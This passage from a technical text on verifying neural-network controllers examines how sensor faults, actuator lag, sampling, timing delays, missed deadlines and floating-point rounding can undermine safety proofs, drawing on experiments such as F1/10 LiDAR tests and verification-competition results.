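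The tool, Verisig, had to cut the strip into pieces a few millimetres wide and verify each separately. It succeeded for seven of the twelve controllers. It had not finished for four others after ten hours on the smallest pieces, and it crashed for the remaining one.

Then they drove all twelve in a real corridor with the same dimensions as the model, ten runs of seven seconds each. They did one set of runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and another with the corridor as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

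| Controllers | Proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DDPG | completed, in pieces of 0.2 cm | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five TD3 | completed, in pieces of 0.5 cm | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Four DDPG | unfinished | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| One TD3 | tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All twelve | | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

About 90 per cent of the runs were safe with the surfaces covered. In the unmodified corridor, 63 per cent were safe, and one of the verified controllers crashed in all ten runs.

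The cause was missing LiDAR reflections. When a beam hits a reflective surface at some angles, the light does not return to the sensor, and the reading suggests there is no wall in that direction. Several such readings near a corner look like an opening, and the car steers towards it. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulation by removing five beams around the turn. One of the verified DDPG controllers was then safe in only 24 per cent of simulated runs, while two verified TD3 controllers were safe in 75 and 83 per cent. Ivanov and colleagues also tried to train a controller that could cope with such faults, but did not succeed.

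None of this refutes the proofs, each of which shows that a modelled car with ideal LiDAR stays clear of the walls. But the premise that every beam returns the distance to the wall was false in the unmodified corridor. It was sometimes false in the corridor with covered surfaces too, where faults that the covering had not eliminated also caused crashes. If all the premises had held, the seven verified controllers would not have crashed, but they crashed six times in 70 runs even with the surfaces covered.

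Ivanov and colleagues conclude that, in the covered corridor, verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour. Their figures give this little support, because the verified controllers were safe in 91 per cent of those runs and the others in 90 per cent. The similar rates are not evidence against verification either, since a controller with an unfinished proof may still be safe. The runs suggest that the sensor model was roughly right when few beams failed. They are also a lenient test of the proved property, because a car that came within 10 centimetres of a wall violated it but still counted as safe.

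The training algorithm predicted behaviour much better in the unmodified corridor, where TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Difficulty in verification also hinted at failures, as Ivanov and colleagues point out. The tool needed the smaller pieces for the two verified controllers that failed so often, a sign that their steering changed sharply with small changes in the readings. The proof was equally valid for both groups.

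### Putting the LiDAR faults into the model

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used recordings from these experiments to replace the false premise with a more realistic one. They kept the geometric LiDAR model and added a classifier, a network that predicts which beams will fail at each position and heading of the car. The model sets those beams to the maximum range. They also trained another network, the denoiser, to turn faulty scans back into ideal ones before they reach the controller.

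They then verified one of the TD3 controllers together with the denoiser and the fault model, for a starting strip of the same width. The verifier needed 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each on average, or 2.8 years of computing in total, spread over many processors. The proof covers safe driving when some beams fail, which the 2019 proofs did not.

The new premise is that beams fail where the classifier predicts. For any exact position and heading, it predicts a single pattern of faults, so the model does not cover a beam that fails on one pass and works on the next. Waite and colleagues had only 115 recorded runs and used all of them for training, which left none for testing. On the training data, the classifier used in the proof got every beam right in 87 per cent of scans. The recordings did not include the car's true position, so Waite and colleagues estimated it using the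 same car and LiDAR models. On some scans, the modelled and real readings produced steering commands that differed by the full 30 degrees.

As a further check, Waite and colleagues simulated four of the 2019 controllers with the fault model and no denoiser. They describe all four as already verified, although the 2019 results list two as unfinished. For the controller they went on to verify, 92 per cent of simulated runs were safe, close to the 90 per cent on the real car. For the worst controller, 29 per cent of simulated runs were safe, but the real car had crashed every time. The fault model is therefore too optimistic in at least one case where the faults matter most. They did not drive the car with the denoiser and leave that experiment to future work.

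## What happens in the actuators and between samples?

The motors, valves and gears that turn the controller's output into motion can introduce error. The cart example allowed for this by assuming that the applied speed stays within $a = 0.05$ m/s of the command, which adds at most 0.005 m of position error in each 0.1-second step. A fixed bound like this works well if the actuator's error depends only on the current command, but many actuators also respond to earlier commands.

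*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a real robot joint differs from the ideal one in a simulator, including friction, play in the gears (backlash), flexible transmissions, saturation and delay.

| Effect | Example | How a proof can include it | Extra state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | the motor driver rounds commands to the nearest 0.01 m/s | an error of at most 0.005 m/s | none |
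| Saturation | the motor cannot exceed 0.5 m/s | clip the command in the model | none |
| Lag | the speed approaches the command gradually | a bound on changes in the command, or a lag model | current speed |
| Rate limit | the speed changes by at most 1 m/s per second | the same | current speed |
| Dead time | nothing happens for 0.05 s after a command | the same, with a delay model | earlier commands |
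| Backlash | a gear turns 2 mm before it grips | an error of up to 2 mm, if the margin allows | which side the gear rests on |
| Wear | the motor loses 5 per cent of its speed in a year | a range for the motor's strength | none within a run |
| Fault | a valve sticks | every input the actuator can produce | whether and how it has failed |

Saturation is easier than it looks. The clipped command for a limit $M$ is

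$$-M + \max(0, u + M) - \max(0, u - M),$$

which is a tiny piecewise-linear network, so a verifier for such networks can include it without any approximation. Treating it as a bounded error works only if the commands themselves stay bounded. In the cart example they never exceed 0.08 m/s, so any motor that can reach that speed in both directions never saturates.

If an actuator sticks or runs away, the only safe bound on its output is its full range, as with a faulty LiDAR beam. Some systems have enough working actuators to compensate. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (2023) derives conditions under which a system can still reach a target after losing control over some actuators, when the others respond late. Because of the delay, the controller can guarantee only an approximate position. For most machines, the safety argument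 has to state as a premise that no actuator fails during the run.

### A motor that responds gradually

Suppose the cart's motor has a first-order lag, which means that its speed $v$ approaches the command $u$ at a rate proportional to the remaining difference:

$$\tau \dot{v} = u - v.$$

The time constant $\tau$ is 0.1 seconds, the same as the control period $T$. If the command changes by $\Delta u$, the part of the change still missing after time $t$ is $\Delta u\, e^{-t/\tau}$. The displacement missing at the end of the period is the integral of this:

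$$\int_0^T \Delta u\, e^{-t/\tau}\, dt = \tau\,(1 - e^{-T/\tau})\,\Delta u = 0.0632\,\Delta u.$$

An ideal motor would have produced an extra displacement of $0.1\,\Delta u$ in that period, so 63 per cent of the extra displacement is missing. For a change of 0.1 m/s, the shortfall is 0.0063 m, more than the 0.005 m allowed for the actuators. It grows by another 0.0023 m in the next period, because the motor has still not caught up, and approaches a total of 0.01 m over later periods. An engineer who measures the error only after the motor has settled at a steady commanded speed would not detect this shortfall.

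The current speed affects what happens next, but it is a hidden state for the surrogate, whose only inputs are position and command. Suppose two carts are at the mark with a command of zero, one at rest and the other still rolling at 0.1 m/s. In the next period, the first does not move and the second moves 0.0063 m. The surrogate has to give both the same prediction, so it is wrong by at least 0.0032 m for one of them, however much training data it had.

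A fixed bound can still cover the lag if the command changes slowly. If the command changes by at most $r$ per period and the motor has settled at the start, the missing displacement never exceeds $\tau r$. The allowance of 0.005 m therefore covers any sequence of changes of up to 0.05 m/s per period. Once the cart is running, it stays within this limit, because its position changes by at most 0.015 m per step and its sensor error by at most 0.04 m, which together change the command by at most 0.0275 m/s. The largest change comes at the start, when a cart at rest may receive a command of 0.06 m/s. The missing displacement is then 0.0038 m, which is still within the allowance. The bound on the actuators thus depends on the bound on the sensor. If the sensor error could be 0.10 m either way, the command could change by 0.1 m/s between two successive readings even if the cart stood still.

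The other option is to add the motor's speed to the state:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + 0.1\,u_k - 0.0632\,(u_k - v_k), \qquad v_{k+1} = u_k - 0.368\,(u_k - v_k).$$

The verifier then computes the effect of the lag, so the engineer does not have to bound it in advance. But the starting set must include a range for the speed, and someone has to measure $\tau$ or give a range for it too.

The lag matters more with an aggressive controller. With $u = -10z$, the original surrogate predicts that a cart starting 0.1 m from the mark reaches it after one step and stays there. With the lag, the cart is still 6.3 cm away after one step. It reaches the mark after two steps but is then moving at 0.63 m/s, and it travels up to 4.5 cm past the mark, although the surrogate's reachable sets contain no state beyond it.

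### Does the actuator model make a difference on hardware?

Roboticists have run into this problem outside of proofs, when controllers that worked in simulation failed on the robot. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that plays KLASK, a table game in which each player moves a magnetic striker from below the board. The controllers learned entirely in simulation. At first, the simulated motors were ideal, and training used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical parameters at random in the hope that the real machine will resemble one of the variants. These controllers failed immediately on the hardware because they gave commands that the motors could not follow.

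Ramachandran and colleagues then recorded 12.5 minutes of motion on the real machine and trained a small network to predict the strikers' next velocity from the last ten steps of commands and velocities. Controllers trained with this actuator model, even without domain randomisation, worked on the hardware without further training. For this machine, modelling the actuators accurately helped more than randomising over a wide range of inaccurate models.

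The history is long because the striker reverses slowly relative to the control rate. The machine receives 50 commands a second. A striker moving at 0.5 m/s takes 77 milliseconds to stop and another 111 to reach the same speed in the opposite direction, so a full reversal takes more than nine control periods. A surrogate that receives only the current command would miss most of this. But a verifier that used the learned actuator model would have to include the history in the state, which adds about 40 numbers for the two axes of one striker.

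The learned model is accurate, but its measured errors do not yet establish a bound. Its typical error is 0.013 m/s, and the largest error on three validation trajectories was 0.049 m/s. The model also leaves some effects for the controller to handle, such as the striker on the board trailing the magnet beneath it by about 0.4 cm during changes of direction.

Other machines have shown similar results. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) concludes that transferring a controller from simulation to a heavy vehicle with hydraulic actuators required an accurate actuator model, delays in the simulated actions, and measures that stopped the controller from switching back and forth between extreme commands. The last requirement fits the calculation for the cart, where the error from the lag grows with the change in the command. According to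 *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), learned actuator models were first used for a four-legged robot whose motors drive its joints through springs, and later for an excavator's hydraulics.

Training such a model usually requires measuring the actuator's output, and many robots have no torque sensors. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) avoids this measurement by training a network to correct the simulated motor torque until the simulated joint moves like the real one. This is enough for training a controller. A proof, however, can't treat the correction as a model of the actuator alone, because it may also compensate for errors in the plant model, such as a wrong arm mass. An engineer would then have to bound the error of the corrected simulator as a whole.

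Yamamori and colleagues instead make the actuator fit the model. A control loop in each joint runs 500 times a second and pushes the joint's response towards that of an ideal joint. In a reaching task with a seven-joint arm, the arm's tip strayed from the simulated path by 3.7 cm on average with the motors' factory controller and by 0.26 cm with theirs. But a simple hand-tuned controller reduced the error to 0.47 cm and matched the simulated velocity somewhat better than theirs. These figures are averages over five trials, so they show that the method works but do not bound the worst-case error.

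The approach suits verification because the proof can use the ideal response directly. If someone replaces a motor, the engineer retunes the joint's control loop and remeasures its tracking error, and the proof remains valid as long as the error stays within the old bound. Yamamori and colleagues restrict their claim to motions within the actuator's bandwidth and saturation limits, so the proof would also need to show that the commands stay within those limits.

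### What can happen between two samples?

A discrete-time surrogate predicts where the plant will be at the next sampling instant. Suppose that the cart's position, measured from the mark, oscillates five times a second with an amplitude of 0.2 m, perhaps because it sits on a springy mount:

$$z(t) = 0.2\,\sin(10\pi t).$$

A sensor that samples at 10 Hz takes readings at $t = 0, 0.1, 0.2$ and so on, and the sine is zero at each of these times. The cart reaches $-0.2$ m after 0.15 seconds, and the wall is at $-0.15$ m, but the log shows the cart standing still at the mark. A surrogate trained on this log would predict no movement and have zero error on held-out data from the same sensor. Recording at a different rate would reveal the motion, but recording for longer would not.

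Bounds derived from recordings also hold only at particular instants. Reachset conformance covers the time steps at which outputs were recorded, and a conformal margin covers the instants used to compute its score. Certified closeness to differential equations avoids this limitation if the equations are right, because it bounds the error in the rate of change.

The simplest remedy is the speed margin already used for the cart. If the plant never moves faster than $V$, it is never more than $VT/2$ from its position at the nearest sample. The oscillation above reaches 6.3 m/s, far beyond the 0.2 m/s assumed for the cart. Faster machines need a larger margin. At 2.4 m/s and 10 samples a second, the F1/10 car would need 12 cm, a large part of the 30 cm it must keep from the walls.

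A limit $A$ on acceleration often gives a smaller margin. Between two samples, the plant then stays within

$$\frac{A\,T^2}{8}$$

of the straight line that joins them. For $A = 1$ m/s² and $T = 0.1$ seconds, this is 1.3 mm. Both limits are facts about the plant, so they need evidence from motor data, a mass and a maximum force, or a fast sensor. One cannot read them off the surrogate. A discrete-time network's Lipschitz constant says nothing about the path between two samples.

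### Flowpipes over each control interval

If the model is a differential equation, the verifier can compute a flowpipe and check the whole interval between samples. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) apply this to ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft by advising them to turn. The version they verify has five networks, and the previous advice determines which one runs. The system issues new advice once a second.

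A check at whole seconds could miss a collision completely. The drone flies at 700 feet per second and the other aircraft at 600, so in a head-on encounter the distance between them shrinks by 1,300 feet in the second between two decisions. The proof defines a collision as coming within 500 feet, and the other aircraft can cross the resulting 1,000-foot-wide circle around the drone in 0.77 seconds. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of the same system as not totally sound because it evaluated the states only at discrete instants.

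Their method computes two boxes for each starting box. The larger one contains every state during the interval, and they compare it with the collision circle. The smaller one contains the states at the end of the interval, and the next step starts from it. One box for a full second would contain many states that the aircraft never reach, so they divide each second into ten steps. They also divide the initial encounters into 198,764 pieces, and halve the difficult pieces along each coordinate. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3 per cent of the initial states safe. The share was only about 75 per cent for aircraft approaching from ahead on the left or right.

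The flowpipe covers the model's motion between samples, but the model still has ideal actuators. It responds instantaneously to a new command, an assumption Clavière and colleagues call "not quite realistic" but common. A real aircraft has to bank before it turns. Suppose the turn rate followed the advice with a time constant of one second. After a change of 3 degrees per second in the commanded turn rate, the drone's heading would settle about 3 degrees behind the model's, and ten seconds later the two would be roughly 300 feet apart, more than half the radius of the collision circle.

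### A continuous-time surrogate learned from samples

If there are no trusted equations for the plant, the surrogate can learn the rate of change, as in DiffReach's continuous mode, and the verifier can compute a flowpipe from that learned rate. But the flowpipe describes how the surrogate behaves between samples, and the recordings give the plant's state only at the samples.

Suppose an engineer estimates the plant's velocity by subtracting two positions recorded a time $h$ apart and dividing by $h$. If each reading may be wrong by $\nu$ and the acceleration never exceeds $A$, the estimate of the velocity at the earlier instant is wrong by at most

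$$\frac{2\nu}{h} + \frac{A h}{2}.$$

Faster sampling reduces the second term and increases the first. The error is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\nu/A}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\nu A}$. With the cart's own sensor, where $\nu = 0.02$ m, and $A = 1$ m/s², the error is 0.28 m/s. The cart never receives a speed command above 0.13 m/s, so we could not tell from this data which way it was moving. With a reference instrument accurate to 0.1 mm, sampling every 0.02 seconds, the error drops to 0.02 m/s. This equals the model error assumed for the cart, which is 0.002 m in a tenth of a second. The instrument could therefore barely support that figure, and only if the surrogate agreed perfectly with its measurements.

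The acceleration limit also appears in this formula, so a continuous-time surrogate still needs a premise about the time between samples. An oscillating cart would cause the same error in it as in a discrete-time surrogate. A sensor that measures velocity directly, such as a wheel encoder with a fast clock, reduces the difficulty if the wheels do not slip.

### Verifying a controller that acts continuously

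*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* removes sampling from the controller. It reports that faster controllers usually perform better but are harder to verify. Its example is the taxiing aircraft of Katz and colleagues. Using the same division into 16,384 cells, it counts the cells from which it could show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

| Control frequency | Cells shown safe |
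|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |

The loss at 100 Hz comes from the grid cells, not from the aircraft becoming more dangerous. If the grid has 128 cells across roughly 20 metres of runway, each is about 16 cm wide. At 5 m/s and a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts less than 1 cm sideways in a hundredth of a second, which may take it just over the border of its cell. The analysis doesn't track where in the new cell the aircraft is, so it must allow for the aircraft already being at the far side and crossing another border a hundredth of a second later. The analysis therefore allows the aircraft to move sideways by one cell per step, or about 16 metres per second.

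For the continuous case, the method replaces the controller in each cell with a linear formula plus an interval of uncertainty. Standard reachability tools can handle the resulting differential equation, and the number of steps no longer depends on the control frequency. The method fits the formula to sampled outputs of the network and sets the interval from the largest deviations found. The aircraft may leave its cell during a step, so each formula has to be valid over a larger region. If the computed states leave this region, the method enlarges it and starts again.

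The figure of 84 per cent is not fully proven, because samples may miss the largest deviation. The authors tried to check the intervals with two network verifiers, which returned no result for around 80 per cent of the cells, even with a 12-hour limit for one of them. Most of the remaining cells passed, and a few failed with deviations about 5 per cent beyond the interval. After widening every interval by 10 per cent, the authors still found 83 per cent of the cells safe, but the verifiers could not confirm most of the wider intervals either.

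Continuous action is also an idealisation, since every digital controller samples. *Reach-avoid Analysis for Sampled-data Systems with Measurement Uncertainties* (2023) warns that a controller which reaches its goal and avoids danger in continuous time may fail to do so when sampled. For example, the cart with $u = -25z$ reaches the wall in a single step of 0.1 seconds. If the same controller acted continuously, the cart would glide to the mark without crossing it, but a sampled version would have to act at least 25 times a second to do the same. A proof for continuous action therefore needs an allowance for how much the command could have changed since the last sample. Similarly, the proof for 1 Hz does not cover the same aircraft at 10 Hz. The authors write that real systems run at neither a fixed nor a continuous frequency, and they leave varying frequencies to future work.

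### From measurement to motion

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explains that the zero-order hold is necessary in practice because a computer cannot evaluate the network at every instant. The usual model also assumes that the computer measures the state, evaluates the network and changes the command at the same instant. On the physical machine, each of these steps takes time. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) lists several sources of delay, including object recognition in vehicles, low sampling rates, large motors that need time to speed up, and communication links.

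A delay can wreck a controller that works perfectly without one. Take the cart with $u = -10z$ again, now with an ideal motor. Without delay, it stops at the mark after one step. If each command takes effect one period late, the cart obeys

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - z_{k-1}.$$

The plant starts at rest 0.1 m from the mark and stays there for one step, until the first command arrives. It then passes through the mark to 0.1 m on the other side, comes back, and swings between the two positions forever. With $u = -0.5z$, the same delay makes hardly any difference.

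Clavière and colleagues build a delay of exactly one period into their model. The computer samples the state at the start of a period and applies the resulting command at the start of the next, so the network's execution time can vary as long as it stays below one period. This turns an uncertain delay into a known one, but the command is based on older information than if it were applied as soon as it was ready.

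Where the command takes effect as soon as it is ready, the verifier has to cover a range of delays. If the delay lies between $d_1$ and $d_2$ and is shorter than a period, it can do this in each control interval as follows:

1. It includes the previous command in the state, since that command is still in force when the interval begins.
2. It propagates the states under the previous command up to time $d_1$.
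3. From $d_1$ to $d_2$, it allows every command between the previous one and the new one, because the switch may come at any moment.
4. From $d_2$ to the end of the interval, it uses the new command.

For the cart, this reduces to one extra term. With a delay $d_k$ of up to 0.03 seconds,

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + 0.1\,u_k + d_k\,(u_{k-1} - u_k).$$

Once the cart is running, the command changes by at most 0.0275 m/s per step, and the delay causes an error of at most 0.0008 m. The delay alone is harmless here, but in the first step from rest, the delay and the motor's lag together cause an error of up to 0.0048 m, almost the entire allowance for the actuators.

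Jitter, the variation in the time between updates, also affects how long each command is held. If a period of 0.1 seconds can last up to 0.11, the cart can travel for an extra 0.01 seconds, which adds up to 0.0008 m at its largest command of 0.08 m/s. *Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions* (2020), whose case study is an electromechanical brake, gains much of its efficiency from the assumption that software events follow a strictly periodic clock. This assumption is reasonable for a controller with a dedicated processor and a hardware timer, but much less so for one that shares a computer with a camera pipeline.

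An analysis can easily count a delay twice or miss it, because the same delay can appear under sensing as an old reading, under actuation as dead time, or in the computation between them. Only the total delay from measurement to motion affects the plant. A reading that is 30 milliseconds old, 20 milliseconds of computation and 50 milliseconds of dead time in the motor add up to a full control period for the cart, although each might look negligible to the engineer responsible for it. Online planners have even longer delays. At the rate Shen and Chou's planner runs, the robot may start a plan from an estimate 0.1 to 0.2 seconds old, so the box around that estimate has to cover any movement since the estimate was made.

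*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) derives safety certificates for neural controllers that hold for any delay. Many safe systems cannot satisfy such a strong condition. No such certificate can exist for the cart with $u = -0.5z$ applied continuously, because its oscillations grow once the delay exceeds about 3.1 seconds. Tolerance bands on timing apply to more systems. Gaukler, in *Safety Verification of Real-Time Control Systems with Flexible Timing*, presents methods to find how far the timing may deviate before the control error becomes too large or the loop becomes unstable, with a separate tolerance for each input and output.

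### When the computer misses a deadline

Even a well-designed computer sometimes misses a deadline. Requiring every computation to finish on time in the worst case often means buying a processor that is idle most of the time. Weakly hard constraints instead allow a limited number of missed deadlines, such as at most $m$ in any $K$ consecutive periods. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) gives the example of a task that sends throttle commands to a vehicle 20 times a second and can tolerate at most three misses in 20.

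A rule that allows three misses in any 20 consecutive periods allows all three to come in a row. If the actuator keeps the last command, the throttle then stays unchanged for four periods, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 18 metres per second travels 3.6 metres. If the rule applied to fixed blocks of 20 periods instead, three misses at the end of one block could be followed by three at the start of the next, and the throttle could stay unchanged for 0.35 seconds.

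The proof must also state what the machine does when the new command is late. In the model behind *SAW* (2020), a tool that checks the safety of weakly hard systems, the controller applies a command of zero after a miss. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes safety analyses in which the actuator holds its previous value. With $u = -10z$ and an ideal motor, the cart's first command takes it to the mark at 1 m/s. If the computer then misses two deadlines, the cart runs into the wall if the motor holds this command, but stays at the mark if the motor receives zero. For a quadrotor, zero thrust would be more dangerous than holding the previous command.

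A verifier can account for misses by following two branches at every step, one with a new command and one without. Over the cart's 20 steps, this gives more than a million patterns, but only 1,351 contain three misses or fewer. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for longer horizons and larger systems.

An alternative is to bound how far late commands can push the system from its ideal path. *Quantifying the gap between embedded control models and time-triggered implementations* (Yazarel, Girard and colleagues) shows how to calculate this deviation for linear systems with linear controllers on a computer that gives each task a fixed time slot. In *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties*, Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should study this deviation as well as stability. A stable robot eventually returns to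 its path after a few missed deadlines, but it may hit something on the way. If the deviation is at most 2 cm, the engineer can widen the surrogate's reachable sets by another 2 cm and keep the rest of the proof unchanged.

The limit on missed deadlines needs evidence from the deployed computer. Even after many measurements, the network's longest possible execution time may exceed the longest observed. *Statistical Verification of Controllers under Timing Uncertainties* describes reachability analysis for this kind of deviation as either computationally intractable or too conservative, and proposes a Bayesian test that yields tighter bounds with high confidence. The result depends on the pattern of misses used in the test. Later installing a logging program on the same processor may change that pattern, even if the controller, the surrogate and the plant stay the same.

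## Is the arithmetic of the verifier and of the deployed network covered?

The computer that runs the controller stores every number with a limited number of digits, and so does the computer that runs the verifier. Two of the nine premises concern the resulting errors: the deployed network gives almost the same output as the network in the proof, and the verifier never computes a set that is too small. Three different things can make them false:

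- The verifier's method is sound on paper, but its program rounds a bound the wrong way.
- The verifier, or a solver that it calls, contains a programming error.
- The verifier correctly analyses the network as a formula in real numbers, but the machine evaluates the formula with rounding and gets a different output.

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would remove its rounding errors, but it would not fix the programming error or remove the rounding on the machine that runs the deployed network.

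### A sum that depends on its order

A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. A computer that keeps three significant digits computes 1000 + 1 − 1000 as 0, because the intermediate result 1001 needs four digits and the computer rounds it to 1000. If it subtracts 1000 before adding 1, it gets 1.

Real computers keep 24 binary digits in single precision and 53 in double precision, so the effect appears with larger numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

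Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The order of addition doesn't affect the sum in real arithmetic, but it can when a computer rounds intermediate results. A graphics processor divides a sum among parallel units, and the grouping can depend on the software library or on how many inputs it processes together. *TAO* (2025) lists regrouped sums, merged operations, and the scheduling of parallel work as reasons why a network's output can vary from run to run.

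### Rounding inside the verifier

A verifier can stay sound despite rounding by using interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and, after every operation, rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. If the verifier rounds to the nearest number instead, a bound can land on the wrong side of the true value. Near 2.2 metres, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.24 micrometres apart, so rounding one result moves a bound by at most 0.12 micrometres. One such error is harmless for a cart, but computing a flowpipe takes thousands of operations per step, and the errors can accumulate.

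Reachability tools must also round safely in computations outside the networks. In a Taylor model, the rounding errors in the polynomial's coefficients must be included in the error interval. DiffReach accepts an enclosure if the recomputed error interval fits inside the guessed one. If rounding makes a recomputed interval that is slightly too wide appear to fit, DiffReach accepts the enclosure even though the condition that justifies it does not hold.

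Verifiers that call an optimisation solver also depend on the solver's arithmetic. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network that provokes numerical errors in such solvers. When Szász and colleagues tested their own set of verifiers on this network, three of the eight configurations that returned a result missed its planted behaviour. All three use optimisation in some form, while the verifiers that rely on sound bound propagation detected the behaviour.

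It is often hard to find out how a tool treats rounding. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives short descriptions of 13 verifiers that took part in the annual competition. Only PyRAT's description includes a claim of floating-point soundness, and that claim is limited to CPUs. PyRAT competed on a machine that also had a GPU, so the claim may not cover all of its results. CORA and NNV can also analyse closed loops. Their descriptions include no such claim, although a short description may simply omit it.

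Researchers disagree about whether CROWN, the bounding method that DiffReach uses for its networks, is safe against rounding errors. Szász and colleagues count it among the methods that correctly bound the real-valued output despite floating-point computation. But Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, report that they constructed networks for which rounding errors make CROWN give wrong results. The two papers may be describing different implementations, so knowing that a program uses CROWN is not enough to tell whether it rounds safely.

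### Wrong answers in competitions

Competitions offer some evidence about programming errors, because many tools answer the same questions. Each VNN-COMP task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a counterexample they can reproduce.

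Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a network sometimes gave different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so the counterexample violated the property on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001.

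| Tool | Incorrect, exact check | Incorrect, with tolerance | "Holds" answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For every tool, the increase in incorrect results equals the number of "holds" answers it lost, so every additional error is a claim that a property holds, contradicted by a borderline counterexample. SobolBox has the most additional errors because it searches for violations by sampling, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound. The other four tools lost 51 "holds" answers between them, some or all of which may have been right, because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, a property can hold exactly but fail when checked with a tolerance. Even a correct answer of this kind is a poor basis for a claim about a machine, since the property may hold by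 less than the machine's rounding error.

For 2026 the organisers tightened the rules by running every counterexample with one fixed version of the software and checking it without tolerance. A counterexample whose output missed the violation by up to 0.0001 still earned its tool full points, but it could no longer overturn another tool's "holds" answer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also uses floating-point numbers, so it can't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

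The count of incorrect results includes missing counterexamples, so it is a poor measure of false proofs. Agate had 955 incorrect results, more than all the other tools together. Its developer reports that a late bug in the step that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. Such a bug lowers the tool's score but is not a safety risk, because it affects only the reports of violations. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum had 58, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had one, against 3,164 correct answers. The published totals do not show how many of these were false claims of safety, which are the only errors that could invalidate a safety proof.

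Some benchmarks test for false proofs more directly. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and half of the puzzles have a solution, which counts as a violation. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find, and the winner's one incorrect result was on this benchmark. Each network in cersyve combines a plant's dynamics, its controller and a safety certificate, which comes close to a proof with a surrogate, but the benchmark has only 12 tasks. Having no incorrect results on such tests is good evidence, though a bug may depend on a type of layer or a size of network that the tests do not include. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, had no incorrect results in the main track and 3,108 correct answers. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so its record may matter more than usual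 when deciding whether to trust it.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCH-COMP's category for neural networks, which is closer to the subject of plant models because it covers controllers in closed loops. Wrong answers are harder to detect in closed-loop analysis. If a tool returns a flowpipe, an outsider can simulate many runs and check whether they stay inside. A run that leaves the flowpipe shows that the computed set is too small only if it leaves by a clear margin, because simulation rounds too and an exit of a billionth of a metre could be rounding error. Even if all the simulated runs stay inside, the flowpipe may omit rare ones. Agreement between two tools is somewhat better evidence, provided they do not share a library or a misreading of the task.

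### A verified image classifier that fails when it runs

Even a verifier without bugs or unsafe rounding may analyse a different function from the one the machine computes. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this with image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier that either certifies that no permitted change to an image alters its label or returns a change that does. They searched for failures in three steps:

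1. They darkened a natural image until the verifier could only just certify it. Darkening it further, by less than a ten-millionth of its original brightness, would make the certification fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted variant of this image that the network classified with the least confidence.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the running network misclassified it.

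Jia and Rinard applied the method to five implementations of the same operation in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. Each implementation rounds differently and needed its own images. When they changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the outputs fluctuated erratically. No neuron switched between active and inactive, so the fluctuation came from accumulated rounding errors.

These failures occur extremely close to the boundary between two labels, and Jia and Rinard had to search for them deliberately. Their verifier also made small numerical errors, for which they allowed 0.000003 in part of the search. The result shows that a certificate with no margin can be false for the running network, but not how often an ordinary image would fail.

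### Theoretical and practical soundness

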